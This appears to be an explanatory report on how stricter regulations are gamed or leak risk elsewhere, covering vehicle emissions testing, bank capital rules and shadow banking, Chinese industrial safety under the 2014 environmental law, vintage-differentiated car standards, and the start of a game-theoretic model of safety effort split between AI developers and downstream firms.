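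The gap between manufacturers widened under the stricter standard. Among Euro 5 cars, the worst makes emitted almost three times as much NOx on average as the best, and among Euro 6 cars, about ten times as much. Renault-Nissan showed no improvement between the two standards, and Fiat seemed to have become worse.

### Testing on the road

From September 2017, the Euro 6d-TEMP rules required manufacturers to test new models on the road with portable instruments. A test typically lasts one and a half to two hours, and traffic, weather and gradients vary. An engine that controls NOx only in a narrow range of conditions is likely to fail, and making it control NOx across most of the conditions the test permits comes close to a real reduction in emissions. In the model, the on-road test greatly increases k.

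The diesel limit stayed at 0.08 grams per kilometre, and the on-road rules at first allowed cars to emit 2.1 times that amount. If only the stated limit mattered, the change should have achieved little.

Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025), in *Detected or not?*, analysed 359,502 roadside measurements of passenger cars from Poland, Italy, the Czech Republic and Switzerland between 2021 and 2023. They estimated the background noise in their instruments using electric cars and petrol hybrids, which should emit little or no NOx. A large share of the NOx readings from the newest diesels, which had passed the on-road test, were too low for the instruments to reliably distinguish from zero. In Milan the typical reading for these diesels was 0.1 grams per kilogram of fuel, compared with the 15 to 25 grams that IVL had found for Euro 5 cars in Gothenburg.

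Those two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Yang and colleagues use the most common value, which a few very dirty cars hardly affect, while most other studies report averages. But this can't explain a difference of more than a hundredfold. How the newest cars will age is less certain, since none of those measured was more than about six years old. The European Commission has proposed that member states use remote sensing to screen at least 30 percent of their registered vehicles, which would help find cars whose emission controls have failed.

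On-road testing probably caused most of the fall, although no new European diesels were exempt from it and could serve as a comparison group. Cheaper technology would also raise the real share, by lowering a, but the best early Euro 6 cars show that manufacturers already had equipment that worked. In 2017 the rest had to match them. Two other changes could have contributed. The AA's *Euro emissions standards*, a guide from the British motoring organisation, notes that a more realistic laboratory test arrived at the same time. The Volkswagen scandal had also made manufacturers more afraid of being caught. Both changes would make gaming less attractive, so they support the model's explanation but make it harder to credit the road test alone.

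### The carbon-dioxide standard

Manufacturers also gamed the EU's CO₂ standard, and here Reynaert could estimate by how much. The EU announced the standard in 2007, phased it in from 2012 and made it fully binding in 2015. It aimed to reduce emissions from new cars by 18 percent, to an average of 130 grams per kilometre across each manufacturer's sales.

The further a manufacturer exceeded its target, the larger the penalty. One that stayed at 146 grams, about the 2007 average, would have owed €1,280 per car, or nearly 6 percent of the average price. Every firm in the study met its full target by 2014. But the penalty depended on the official rating, so a firm could avoid it either by making its cars more efficient or by gaming the test.

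Reynaert studied sales and technical data for cars in seven countries, which made up about 90 percent of the EU market, from 1998 to 2011. Average official emissions fell by 14 percent between 2007 and 2011. Average weight rose by 1 percent and power by 3 percent, so manufacturers hadn't cut emissions by selling smaller or weaker cars. He therefore compared similar cars over time and found that the annual rate of improvement in official fuel efficiency rose by about 2.4 percentage points after 2007.

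He then repeated the analysis on the smaller sample of cars for which estimates of on-road fuel use were available. He and James Sallee had derived these estimates from about 22 million fuel-station visits. On the road, the annual rate of improvement rose by only about 0.7 percentage points. He concluded that about 30 percent of the extra progress after 2007 was real and 70 percent was gaming. In the model above, this means k was a little less than half of a.

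Reynaert simulated the car market with and without the standard to separate its effect from those of changes in national car taxes and the economy. He lacked data on the cost of gaming, so he assumed it made up a fixed 70 percent of every official improvement rather than letting firms choose the share.

| Simulated outcome | Standard as enforced | Full enforcement, no gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Change in actual CO₂ emissions | −4.9 percent | −12.6 percent |
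| Combined loss to buyers and manufacturers | €3.2 billion | €5.4 billion |
| Value of the CO₂ saved | €0.3 billion | €0.9 billion |
| Net benefit, including indirect effects | €0.9 billion | €2.9 billion |

Better enforcement would have more than doubled the reduction in emissions. The 90 percent confidence intervals don't overlap, at 3.6 to 6.5 percent with actual enforcement and 10.6 to 14.8 percent with better enforcement. Both estimates understate progress toward the 18 percent target, because Reynaert measures them from a fleet that has already improved by the 6 percent he expected without the standard.

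If only CO₂ benefits are counted, enforcement would have increased the policy's net loss, because buyers would have paid more for cars and manufacturers would have earned less. Enforcement would have been worthwhile only when Reynaert also counts the benefits of less traffic and of fuel savings that buyers undervalue when they choose a car. He says his traffic estimate is probably an upper bound.

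The design of the standard also affected how much firms could gain from gaming. Heavier cars had a more lenient target, which Germany had lobbied for and France and Italy had opposed. In the simulations, a single target for all weights would have reduced emissions by 11.7 percent even with the same rate of gaming. Firms would have changed their prices to sell more low-emission cars, and that reduction doesn't depend on test accuracy in the same way. But a single target would have cost buyers €7.6 billion, about three times the cost of the standard as enforced.

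Governments could have noticed the gaming earlier. Reynaert cites a 2017 European Parliament report which found that France, Germany and Italy had evidence of emission controls not working properly on the road but failed to investigate. All three countries had large car industries to protect. Member states had also underfunded their testing facilities, and carmakers paid for them instead.

Car buyers had little reason to press for change either. In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, Reynaert and Sallee (2021) found that buyers gained on balance from gaming, even when they believed the misleading official fuel figures, because firms passed on much of the savings from not complying properly.

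## Bank capital rules: lending that moves outside the regulated sector

Carmakers met stricter limits by improving their test results more than their cars' actual performance. A bank that faces a stricter capital requirement can instead sell its loans to a firm the rule doesn't cover. The bank becomes safer and its reported figures are accurate, but the loans still exist and someone else now bears the risk.

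### Capital requirements and shadow banks

A capital requirement sets the minimum share of a bank's assets that its owners must fund with their own money instead of debt. Suppose a bank has lent $100, using $92 from depositors and other creditors and $8 from shareholders. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the shareholders absorb the loss and the bank can still pay everyone it owes. If borrowers fail to repay $10, the bank is $2 short. It would have survived that loss if shareholders had provided $12. Shareholders with more of their own money at stake also have less reason to gamble.

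Regulators adjust capital requirements for risk. A $100 loan to a weak company may count as $150 of assets, so the bank needs more capital to hold it. The Tier 1 ratio, the most widely used measure, is the bank's most reliable capital, mainly shareholders' equity, divided by its risk-weighted assets. The current international standard, Basel III, dates from 2010.

If the minimum ratio rises from 8 to 10 percent, the bank in the example can raise another $2 from shareholders. Alternatively, it can sell $20 of loans and repay debt with the proceeds, since its $8 of capital is 10 percent of the remaining $80 of loans.

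The buyer may be a shadow bank. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Unintended Consequences of Banking Regulations* (2022) quotes the Financial Stability Board, an international body, which defines shadow banking as "credit intermediation involving entities and activities outside the regular banking system". Hedge funds, money market funds and the investment vehicles that bundle company loans fit this definition. Most of this business is lawful and much of it is useful. But shadow banks have no insured deposits and may be unable to borrow from the central bank in a crisis, so they can run out of money when borrowers need them most.

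### Plantin's model

In *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation*, Plantin (2014) showed how a stricter requirement can increase total risk. In his model, a household keeps money in a bank and later uses it to buy goods from an entrepreneur, who must plan production in advance. If the bank's loans go bad, the household has less to spend and the entrepreneur has to change his plans at a cost.

The bank doesn't bear that cost. Its owners want cash now because they may have a profitable investment outside banking that only they can fund, so they borrow against everything the loans might repay, which is more than would be best for society. A regulator can improve matters by limiting the share of the risky repayments that the bank may pledge to its creditors. The rest belongs to the shareholders and absorbs losses, so lowering the permitted share amounts to raising the capital requirement.

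Now suppose the bank can secretly sell further claims on its loans to a money market fund, which gets its money from the same household. The fund can't tell good loans from bad ones. Say two of ten banks have bad loans and eight have good ones, and four of those eight have a profitable outside investment. Under the rule, all ten pledge the same share of their loans, so creditors pay the average value, 80 cents for each dollar of promised risky repayment. In the secret market, the four banks with good loans and no outside investment stay away because they would have to sell too cheaply. The fund pays only 67 cents, because two of the six remaining sellers have bad loans.

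When the regulator cuts the amount a bank may pledge by $10, the bank loses $8 in cash. To raise that $8, it has to sell $12 of claims at 67 cents on the dollar. The household ends up more exposed to that bank's loans than before.

The table continues the example, assuming that a bank with an outside investment wants $70 in cash for each $100 of promised risky repayment. Risk means the variance of the household's money, which determines the entrepreneur's costs in the model. It is scaled so that the risk with an unregulated bank equals 100.

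| Share the bank may pledge under the rule | Share it sells secretly | Risk if secret sales were impossible | Risk with secret sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 87.5% | 0% | 77 | 77 |
| 50% | 45% | 25 | 79 |
| 25% | 75% | 6 | 84 |
| 0% | 100% | 0 | 83 |

The first tightening reduces risk because the bank can still raise the cash it wants without accepting the fund's low price. After that, the bank undoes each further step and risk rises slightly, even though the four banks that avoid the secret market become safer. Once the permitted share falls below 25 percent, the bank has nothing left to sell, so tightening slightly reduces risk again. The increase in risk is modest here, but much of the expected benefit is lost. At a permitted share of 50 percent, the regulator expects a risk score of 25, but the actual score is 79.

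Plantin concludes that a regulator may do better to relax the requirement until the shadow market closes, which happens at 87.5 percent in this example. The alternative is to set the strictest requirement and accept a very active shadow market. Which is better depends on the numbers, and strictness looks better when banks are unlikely to need that market.

The result holds only if the regulator cannot see the secret sales and the bank wants the cash badly enough to replace all it has lost. Buyers must also pay less outside the rule, since at equal prices the bank would sell only $10 to replace $10. And the discount must not grow much as sales increase. Plantin examines a version in which each extra sale costs more than the last, and finds that tightening backfires only if those costs rise slowly compared with the fall in returns on the outside investment. If they rise quickly, the bank stops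 selling before it has offset the rule's effect.

His account of the years before 2008 makes the first assumption believable. Banks moved loans into separate vehicles financed by money market funds, and promised to support the vehicles if they ran short of cash. These guarantees required little capital because they formally covered cash shortages and not bad loans. But the vehicles could return loans to the bank at full price before the losses became official, so the bank still carried much of the risk of loans that had left its balance sheet.

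### What happened to American corporate loans

Irani, Iyer and colleagues (2021), in *The Rise of Shadow Banking*, measured how much lending moves to nonbanks when banks are short of capital. They used American supervisors' confidential register of syndicated loans above $20 million, which several lenders fund jointly. The register lists every lender's share each year, so the researchers could see who sold and who bought. They focused on term loans, which pay out the full amount at the start. Shadow banks and other nonbanks held about 20 percent of these loans in 1993 and 70 percent in 2014.

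Capital rules didn't necessarily cause that rise, since banks with little capital might also hold worse loans and sell them for that reason. Irani and colleagues therefore compared banks that held shares in the same loan in the same year. The borrower and the contract terms are identical, so differences in selling must come from the banks. A bank whose Tier 1 ratio was 1 percentage point lower was about 0.16 points more likely to sell part of its share in a given year. For loans that supervisors had marked as troubled, which can require more capital, the figure was about 0.5 points.

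Banks differ in other ways too, so the researchers also looked for a change in capital requirements that was unrelated to corporate lending. In June 2012 American regulators proposed their version of Basel III. One surprise for banks was a lower limit on how much of their common equity could come from rights to collect payments on other lenders' mortgages for a fee. The proposal cut the limit from 50 percent to 10 percent, so a bank with a large mortgage-collection business looked short of capital, whatever the quality of its company loans.

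In the next quarter, each extra percentage point of shortfall made a bank about 0.4 percentage points more likely to sell part of a given loan, a relative increase of roughly 15 percent over the average chance of 2.5 percent. Banks with above-average holdings of the mortgage rights were more than 1 percentage point more likely to sell. The effect disappeared when the researchers reran the test as if the announcement had come a quarter earlier, as it should if the announcement caused it.

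Nonbanks bought some of what these banks sold, but the immediate shift was small. The regression implies that a capital shortfall 1 percentage point larger raised the nonbank share of a loan by about 0.1 points in one quarter. Over the longer period from 1993, a fall of 2.1 points in the average capital ratio of a loan's banks was associated with a rise of 3.25 points in the nonbank share. Both estimates are evidence of leakage, but they are far too small to explain the rise in the nonbank share from 20 to 70 percent. Most of that rise must have had other causes, such as investors' growing demand for company loans.

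Loans that move to nonbanks can be less stable in a crisis, depending on how the nonbanks are funded. Irani and colleagues followed 6,439 loans that were outstanding at the end of 2006. By the end of 2008, during the financial crisis, 66 percent had left the register because they were repaid or lenders didn't renew them. The exit rate was about 4 percentage points higher when the share of funding from nonbanks whose investors could withdraw money quickly, such as hedge funds and broker-dealers, was 10 points higher. The share from insurers and pension funds, which have long-term funding, had no such association.

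Companies didn't make up the difference with other syndicated loans. Among listed companies, those that had relied more on nonbanks also had weaker growth in employment and assets. In a smaller sample of 116 traded loans, prices fell by an average of 8.8 cents on the dollar, and by more for loans with more nonbank funding.

Nonbanks did not fund loans at random, so riskier borrowers could explain part of the association, although the researchers found no clear difference in borrowers' financial condition before or during the crisis. A stronger reason for caution is that lenders exposed to quick withdrawals funded only 2 percent of the average loan in 2006. Even if the whole association is causal, they account for less than 1 percentage point of the 66 percent exit rate. Irani and colleagues also decline to say whether shadow banks do harm on balance, because cheaper credit in normal years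 could outweigh some instability in bad ones.

The data end in 2014. Since then, private credit funds, which lend to companies directly instead of buying shares of loans from banks, have grown into a market of more than $1 trillion. The 2008 results suggest that the risk from these funds depends partly on how easily their investors can withdraw. Many investors commit their money for years, which makes the funds more like insurers than hedge funds. But nonbank lenders often borrow from banks, so losses on their loans can still reach the regulated sector.

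### A model in which more shadow banking is safer

Begenau and Landvoigt (2022), in *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System*, reached a more favourable conclusion about strict requirements. They modelled an economy in which commercial banks compete with unregulated shadow banks, and set its parameters to match data on American financial institutions.

Here too, shadow banking grows when the regulator tightens capital requirements. Households value bank debt because they can use it much like money. A higher capital requirement makes commercial banks issue less of it, so households accept a lower return on any bank's debt. Shadow banks can then borrow more cheaply, and they expand and take on more debt relative to their assets.

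But a higher capital requirement also eases the pressure on shadow banks to take risks, because it removes a subsidy to the commercial banks they compete with. The government insures commercial banks' debt, so these banks can borrow cheaply even when they take risks. Competing with them pushes shadow banks to take more risk themselves. In the calibrated model, a higher requirement makes the financial system safer overall, and the best requirement is about 16 percent. Basel III's basic Tier 1 requirement, including its standard buffer, is 8.5 percent, although a ratio in a simplified model doesn't correspond exactly to the legal one.

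The main difference between the two models is what they assume about deposit insurance. Plantin leaves it out and argues that this doesn't matter as long as perfect insurance is impossible. Begenau and Landvoigt assume that commercial banks' debt is fully insured. This insurance gives the banks a subsidy that a stricter rule can take away, and losing it makes risky behaviour less attractive both inside and outside the regulated sector. Plantin's shadow market has no such link to a subsidy, so a tighter rule simply increases the bank's need for that market.

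This makes the disagreement partly empirical. If a higher requirement leads shadow banks to take safer positions, Begenau and Landvoigt are closer to the truth. Irani and colleagues measured who held the loans, not how much risk shadow banks chose to take, so their results don't settle the question. American deposit insurance also covers deposits only up to a limit per depositor, so the real system lies somewhere between the two assumptions.

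Selling loans may also make banks less careful about whom they lend to. In the model in *Shadow Banking and Regulation*, selling loans to shadow banks frees capital for productive investment but weakens a bank's incentive to screen borrowers. The loans would then be riskier from the start, whoever ended up holding them.

### Riskier assets inside the rule

A bank can also keep its loans, meet the requirement and choose riskier assets. Michael Koehn and Anthony Santomero showed in 1980 that a bank required to hold more capital may take more risk to restore its return, and that some banks could become more likely to fail. Jürg Blum added in 1999 that a bank expecting a strict requirement next year may gamble this year to earn more capital, because an extra dollar of it will be worth more to the bank once the requirement applies.

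Paul Calem and Rafael Rob, also writing in 1999, found a U-shaped relation between a bank's capital and its risk-taking. A bank with almost no capital takes large risks, because its owners have little to lose and deposit insurance covers the rest of the losses. With somewhat more capital, it becomes careful. With a great deal, it can take large risks again without much danger of failing. This is less worrying than it sounds, since the extra capital can absorb more losses.

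Risk weights should discourage this response by requiring more capital for riskier loans, but the weights come in broad bands. Irani and colleagues describe a version of the rules that gave all loans to companies rated from BBB+ down to BB− a weight of 100 percent. A bank could therefore replace BBB+ loans with BB− loans and earn more interest without needing more capital.

### When leakage undoes a rule

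Leakage cancels the benefit of a stricter rule only if enough activity moves and the destination is sufficiently more dangerous. Suppose the expected harm per unit inside the rule is h, and tightening reduces it by d. Outside the rule, the harm per unit is k. Every unit that stays saves d, and every unit that moves adds k − h. Total harm is unchanged when the share that moves equals

s = d / (k − h + d)

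If a larger share of lending moves outside the regulated sector, the rule increases risk. The same test applies to any leakage, including AI development that shifts to a rival company or continues inside the original one.

Suppose banks hold $1,000 billion of loans, and each $100 carries an expected $2 of harm to the rest of the economy. A stricter requirement reduces this to $1.50, so total expected harm should fall from $20 billion to $15 billion if the lending stays at banks. If the same loans do $4 of harm per $100 when shadow banks hold them, the benefit disappears once 20 percent of the lending has moved to shadow banks. If they do $2.50 of harm, the benefit disappears once half the lending has moved. If they do $2, the same as at banks before the change, total harm can't rise above the original $20 billion even if all the lending moves.

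The formula assumes that each dollar of lending that leaves the regulated sector becomes one dollar outside it, but in Plantin's example $10 became $12. With that ratio and $4 of harm per $100, the benefit would disappear after about 15 percent of lending had moved, instead of 20 percent.

Irani and colleagues' long-run estimate implies about 1.5 points more nonbank lending for each point of capital that banks lack. If raising the requirement by one point moved 1.5 percent of the lending in this example, shadow banks would have to cause about $35 of harm per $100 to cancel the benefit, more than 17 times what banks caused before. The true shift is probably larger, because the estimate leaves out companies that borrow from a private credit fund without approaching a bank. Even if ten times as much lending moved, shadow banks' loans would have to be about two and a half times as harmful as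 bank loans were before to cancel the benefit.

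## Hazards the rule leaves out: industrial accidents in China and old cars in the United States

When lending moves from banks to other lenders, the risk moves with it. A stricter rule can also increase a different hazard, or leave more of the original one in products the rule doesn't cover. A factory that has to spend more on pollution control may spend less on preventing explosions. A driver who finds cleaner new cars too expensive may keep driving an old one.

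### China's 2014 environmental law

In April 2014 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress revised China's *Environmental Protection Law*, with effect from 1 January 2015. The revision, described in *Dying to Survive* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), worked mainly by increasing the penalties for breaking pollution limits. The old law had capped fines at 1 million yuan, about $160,000 at the time, and the revision removed the cap. Authorities could now fine a firm for each day that a violation continued, so a firm that ignored an order to correct a 100,000-yuan violation owed another 100,000 yuan every day. These daily fines totalled more than 800 million yuan in 2016. Authorities could also halt production and detain people for serious violations or for falsifying data. Pollution became part of local officials' performance reviews.

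Air quality improved after 2014. Chen and colleagues cite research by Michael Greenstone and others that found sharp declines in fine particles, sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide. Satellite measurements also show fewer particles in the air, so the evidence of improvement doesn't depend on what firms reported.

Chen and colleagues suspected that polluting firms had neglected safety to help them comply with pollution rules. Pollution fines came quickly and grew by the day, whereas training workers prevents accidents that might not happen for years. They point to the Tianjiayi chemical plant in Xiangshui, which was penalised ten times for environmental violations and had to shut for four months in 2018. Inspectors had also found safety problems there. The plant exploded in 2019, killing 78 people. But a badly run plant is likely to break both environmental and safety rules, so this case is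 weak evidence that pressure to cut pollution led the plant to neglect safety.

### Counting the accidents

Official accident figures in China can be manipulated, so the researchers searched a database of more than a hundred news outlets for reports that mentioned accidents and deaths. They covered 288 cities from 2008 to 2017 and left out traffic accidents, natural disasters, and coal mines, which had come under a separate safety regime.

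The researchers compared heavily polluting industries, such as steel, oil refining and power generation, with all other industries in the same city. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a local recession, drops out of this comparison. After 2014, the number of accidents per city per year in heavily polluting industries rose by 0.172 relative to the other industries. The researchers report this as a 60.4 percent increase, measured against the two groups' average of 0.285.

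| Data used | Relative increase in accidents per city per year | As a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| News reports, all accidents | 0.172 | 60% |
| News reports, accidents with up to three deaths | 0.119 | 55% |
| Official records | 0.068 | 29% |
| News reports and official records combined | 0.090 | 27% |

The two groups had followed similar trends before 2014, so they probably weren't already diverging. But the estimate measures the gap between them, which can also widen if accidents fall in the comparison industries. Reported accidents did fall overall after 2013. Chen and colleagues attribute this to tighter censorship and argue that the true number may have been rising. As evidence, they note that all five industrial accidents with more than 60 deaths came late in their study period. However, three of them happened in 2013 and 2014, before the revised law took effect.

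The results for 47 cities with stricter enforcement raise the same doubt. The gap widened there by 0.466 accidents a year more than in other cities, but this extra widening came entirely from a drop in accidents in the comparison industries. Relative to other cities, accidents fell by 0.529 in those industries and by about 0.06 in heavily polluting ones.

Censorship could also have produced part of the gap. The deadliest accidents are hard to conceal and tend to happen in polluting industries, so censors may have suppressed a larger share of accidents in other industries. The result for accidents with up to three deaths makes this less likely. However, the official records show only about half the increase, and nobody knows which source is more accurate.

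China's revised work safety law took effect on 1 December 2014, one month before the environmental law, according to Elsinga's *China Enacts New Work Safety Law in Wake of Lethal Accident*. It let authorities suspend firms whose underfunding of safety had made work unsafe, according to Mondaq's *China gets serious about work health and safety*. If the safety law worked better in lightly polluting industries, the comparison would wrongly attribute the difference to the environmental law.

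There is fairly good evidence that accidents became more concentrated in polluting industries, but much weaker evidence that the environmental law increased the total number of accidents. The study still appears to be a working paper, last revised in December 2024.

### Where the safety money went

Chen and colleagues tested their explanation using the reserves that listed Chinese companies report setting aside for safety. After 2014, the reserves of heavily polluting firms fell relative to those of other firms. The main estimate implies a fall of roughly a third, although any percentage is unreliable because many firms report no reserve. The fall also appears among only those firms that report a reserve. But Chinese rules tie the required reserve to output or sales in several hazardous industries, so weak demand for steel and coal could also have reduced it.

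Similar evidence comes from the United States, where censorship isn't a concern. *The Unseen Cost of Green Policies* (Effah, Qi and Zhang, 2024) studied three sets of environmental rules, including California's 2013 carbon market. After each set became stricter, workplace safety violations at regulated firms rose relative to those at other firms, by 31 to 91 percent of the average. Firms with plenty of money showed no such increase. Regulated firms also reduced their safety staff.

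Effah and colleagues explain this with a 1991 theory by economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which managers with several tasks put more effort into those that are easy to measure and carry larger rewards or penalties. In 2024 the maximum American fine for a serious safety violation was $16,131, while the average environmental penalty in the database they used was over $1.6 million. The researchers think new equipment was also part of the cause, because it may have created unfamiliar risks even where firms kept up their safety spending. Their study is a preliminary draft, and a safety violation does not always mean an injury.

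Firms can also make the opposite trade. *From Employer Responsibility to Environmental Irresponsibility* examines a 2011 Chinese law that raised employers' social insurance contributions. Firms responded by treating less of their pollution, and the effect was stronger where environmental regulation was lax. Together, these studies make it plausible that firms under financial pressure cut whichever precaution costs them least to neglect.

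### Accidents and cleaner air together

The accident estimate, even if correct, does not show whether the environmental law did more harm than good. Chen and colleagues also estimated that the law caused 0.678 more deaths per city per year in heavily polluting industries relative to others, or about 195 deaths a year across 288 cities. Two disasters, the 2015 explosion at the port of Tianjin and the 2016 collapse at a power station in Fengcheng, account for roughly 40 percent of the estimated effect.

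If outdoor air pollution killed 500,000 people a year in China, which is lower than many published estimates, the law would have outweighed the estimated 195 extra accident deaths by preventing 0.04 percent of pollution deaths. The news reports certainly missed many accidents. They recorded about 500 deaths a year, while the official count of workplace deaths in 2009 was over 83,000, although that total includes coal mining and other accidents that the study left out. But even if the true increase was 100 times the estimate, a fall of about 4 percent in pollution deaths would have offset it.

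The law didn't cause all of the improvement in air quality, since a national clean-air plan had begun in 2013. Accident victims also tend to be younger than people who die from pollution, so counting years of life lost would narrow the difference. Neither point seems large enough to reverse the conclusion that total harm probably fell. Workers at polluting plants may still have been worse off, as children were when cars first had to have air bags.

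Cleaner air may also have prevented accidents. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication, reports on a study of 5,873 accidents in China over 20 years. The study found that doubling the concentration of fine particles made an accident 2.6 times as likely. This effect is surprisingly large, but even a much smaller one would matter here. Everyone in a city breathes roughly the same air, so the benefit would reach both groups of industries and would not show up when Chen and colleagues compare them. Total accidents could therefore have fallen even if polluting firms did cut their safety spending.

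### Rules that bind only new products

Governments often apply a stricter standard to new products and exempt those already in use. This is usually cheaper in the short run than modifying old equipment, and it avoids opposition from its owners. In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht argued that such a rule can increase pollution for several years. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) explains his reasoning and the evidence that followed.

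A stricter standard makes new cars more expensive, so some buyers choose used ones and the price of used cars rises. Owners then have more reason to repair old cars instead of scrapping them. For example, a car might be worth $1,000 in working order and $200 as scrap. If it needs a $900 repair, the owner scraps it, because the repair would add only $800 to its value. If the price of such cars rises to $1,150, the repair adds $950, so the owner repairs the car and it stays on the road.

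Suppose a fleet has 100 old cars that each emit 10 units of pollution a year, and drivers replace 10 of them each year with new cars that emit 4 units. A stricter standard cuts the emissions of new cars to 3 units, but higher prices reduce replacements to 8 a year.

| Year | Fleet emissions, old standard | Fleet emissions, stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 940 | 944 |
| 5 | 700 | 720 |
| 10 | 400 | 440 |
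| 11 | 400 | 384 |
| 13 and later | 400 | 300 |

The stricter standard raises annual emissions for ten years and then lowers them permanently. Cumulative emissions stay above what they would have been without the change until year 14. Someone who evaluated the standard after five years would conclude that it had backfired, and someone who looked only at new cars would miss the increase in emissions.

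Gruenspecht applied his argument to the limits on carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides that the United States introduced for new cars in 1981. According to Stavins, Gruenspecht calculated that the limits would reduce new car sales by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years. Compared with emissions without the new limits, carbon monoxide would be about 1 percent higher over the first four years and hydrocarbons up to 2 percent higher, while nitrogen oxides would be lower from the start. After six years all three would be lower, and by 1990 carbon monoxide would be 4.5 percent lower and hydrocarbons 15 percent lower.

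Stavins presents these figures as findings, but a paper from 1982 could only have projected most of them. Gruenspecht estimated from past data how sales and scrapping respond to prices, then worked out what the new limits would do. He also calculated that paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars would lead to lower emissions than either the new limits alone or no new limits.

In 2001 he made a similar forecast for a California rule that would have required manufacturers to sell some zero-emission cars. He expected them to recover the cost by raising the price of all their cars, which would cut new car sales by 2 to 3 percent. The extra pollution from older cars would then outweigh the rule's benefit.

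### How many old cars stay on the road

Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, provided the first good nationwide estimate in three decades of how strongly scrapping responds to the price of used cars. They used changes in the price of petrol, because comparing used-car prices directly with scrap rates would mislead. A rise in mechanics' wages, for instance, affects both. When petrol becomes more expensive, an economical used car gains value relative to one that uses more fuel, for reasons unrelated to the cost of repairs.

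Using American car registrations from 1999 to 2009, Jacobsen and van Benthem found that a 10 percent rise in cars' value reduces the rate at which owners scrap them by about 7 percent. For example, a scrap rate of 10 percent a year would fall to about 9.3 percent.

They then simulated the car market to estimate how much this response weakens a fuel-economy standard. They compared an American plan to reach 54.5 miles per gallon by 2025 with an earlier and much weaker target. If scrapping had stayed the same, the stricter plan would have saved about 7.1 billion gallons of petrol by 2025. With delayed scrapping, the simulated saving fell to 6.2 billion, a loss of 12.5 percent. For smaller changes in the standard, the loss was 14 to 16 percent. Under other assumptions about petrol prices, technology and buyers' behaviour, it ranged from 6.6 to 21.4 percent.

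In 2018 the American government cited this research in support of weaker fuel-economy standards. Its analysis predicted that weaker standards would leave six million fewer cars on the road by 2029, and therefore lead to fewer deaths. In a letter to the regulators, *Comment on fleet turnover modeling in the Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2018), Jacobsen and van Benthem objected that the number of cars should rise, because weaker standards make both new and used cars cheaper and so more people should own one. Faster scrapping would partly offset this increase, but they did not believe it could make the fleet shrink.

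Their estimate doesn't refute Gruenspecht, because they studied fuel and he studied exhaust pollutants. An old car may burn somewhat more petrol than a new one, but it can emit many times as much carbon monoxide. Delayed scrapping therefore undermines a pollution standard much more than it does a fuel-economy standard. Their estimate also totals the savings over 16 years, whereas Gruenspecht's increase came in the first few.

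### When the side effect outweighs the gain

The break-even formula from the banking example also works for old products, with an old car's emissions in place of the harm outside the rule and the fall in replacements in place of the lending that moves. In the fleet example, tightening raises emissions at first if replacements fall by more than 1/7, or about 14 percent, and they fell by 20 percent. Suppose instead that an old car emits 50 units of a pollutant and the standard for new cars tightens from 7 to 3.5. Emissions then rise if replacements fall by more than about 7.5 percent. For fuel, an old car might use 5 units and a new one 4, with the standard tightening to 3. Replacements would then have to fall by more than half before fuel use rose. Tightening is most likely to increase harm when new products are already far cleaner than old ones and the stricter standard adds little more.

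When a firm funds pollution control by cutting other precautions, the effect on total harm depends on how much it cuts and how much harm each dollar prevents. Suppose a dollar spent on pollution control prevents $3 of harm and a dollar spent on safety prevents $5. Total harm rises if more than 60 percent of the added pollution spending comes from the safety budget. If a dollar spent on safety prevents less harm than a dollar spent on pollution control, total harm doesn't rise even when all the money comes from safety.

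Those values change as the rule gets stricter. Firms usually make the cheapest pollution reductions first, so each further dollar prevents less pollution. They are also likely to drop their least useful safety measures first, so each further safety cut does more damage. Moderate tightening can therefore reduce total harm while further tightening increases it, and firms with little cash will reach that point soonest. Stricter enforcement of safety rules would make firms less willing to cut safety, though some might then be unable to afford both pollution control and safety and have to close.

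The longer products last, the longer a rule for new ones can do harm. Power plants run for decades, so a temporary increase in their emissions could last much longer than one from cars. Stavins describes a study of American power plants that found environmental regulation had raised their average age by more than 22 percent between 1969 and 1983. But for the most part, the study found that age had no significant effect on emissions. Stavins suggests this may be because the fuel efficiency of new coal plants had stopped improving in the 1970s, so keeping an old plant open made little difference to emissions.

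## A model of AI developers and the firms that build on their models

In AI, a rule for one firm can change how much another firm does to make the same product safe. A company that sells software for summarising doctors' notes usually starts with a general-purpose model, such as GPT or Claude, and adapts it. The model's developer handles training, general testing and safeguards, while the software company handles clinical checks, human review and error monitoring. If the law makes only the software company responsible for safety, the developer may do less and leave the rest to its customer, which economists call free-riding.

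Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari analysed this problem as a game between two firms in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2026). Its best-known result is that a weak minimum standard for the downstream firm can leave the product less safe than it would be with no rule.

### Two firms, one product

The developer moves first and brings the product to a safety level s₀. A second firm, the specialist, adapts the product to its market and brings it to a final level s₁, which can't be lower than s₀. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share δ of that revenue and the specialist receives the rest. Each firm pays for its own safety work, and the cost rises with the square of what it contributes. Their payoffs are

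Developer: δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

where c₀ and c₁ are cost factors. In the full game the firms also choose how well the product performs, but the main result is easier to see without that choice.

We solve the game by starting with the specialist, because it moves last. Suppose r and both cost factors equal 1 and the firms split revenue evenly. Each extra unit of safety earns the specialist 0.5. Once it has added x, adding slightly more costs 2x per unit, so it stops at x = 0.25, where that cost reaches 0.5. The developer knows that the specialist will add 0.25 whatever the developer does, so it faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.50, and each firm's payoff is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

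### A floor for the specialist

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least θ, but sets no requirement for the developer.

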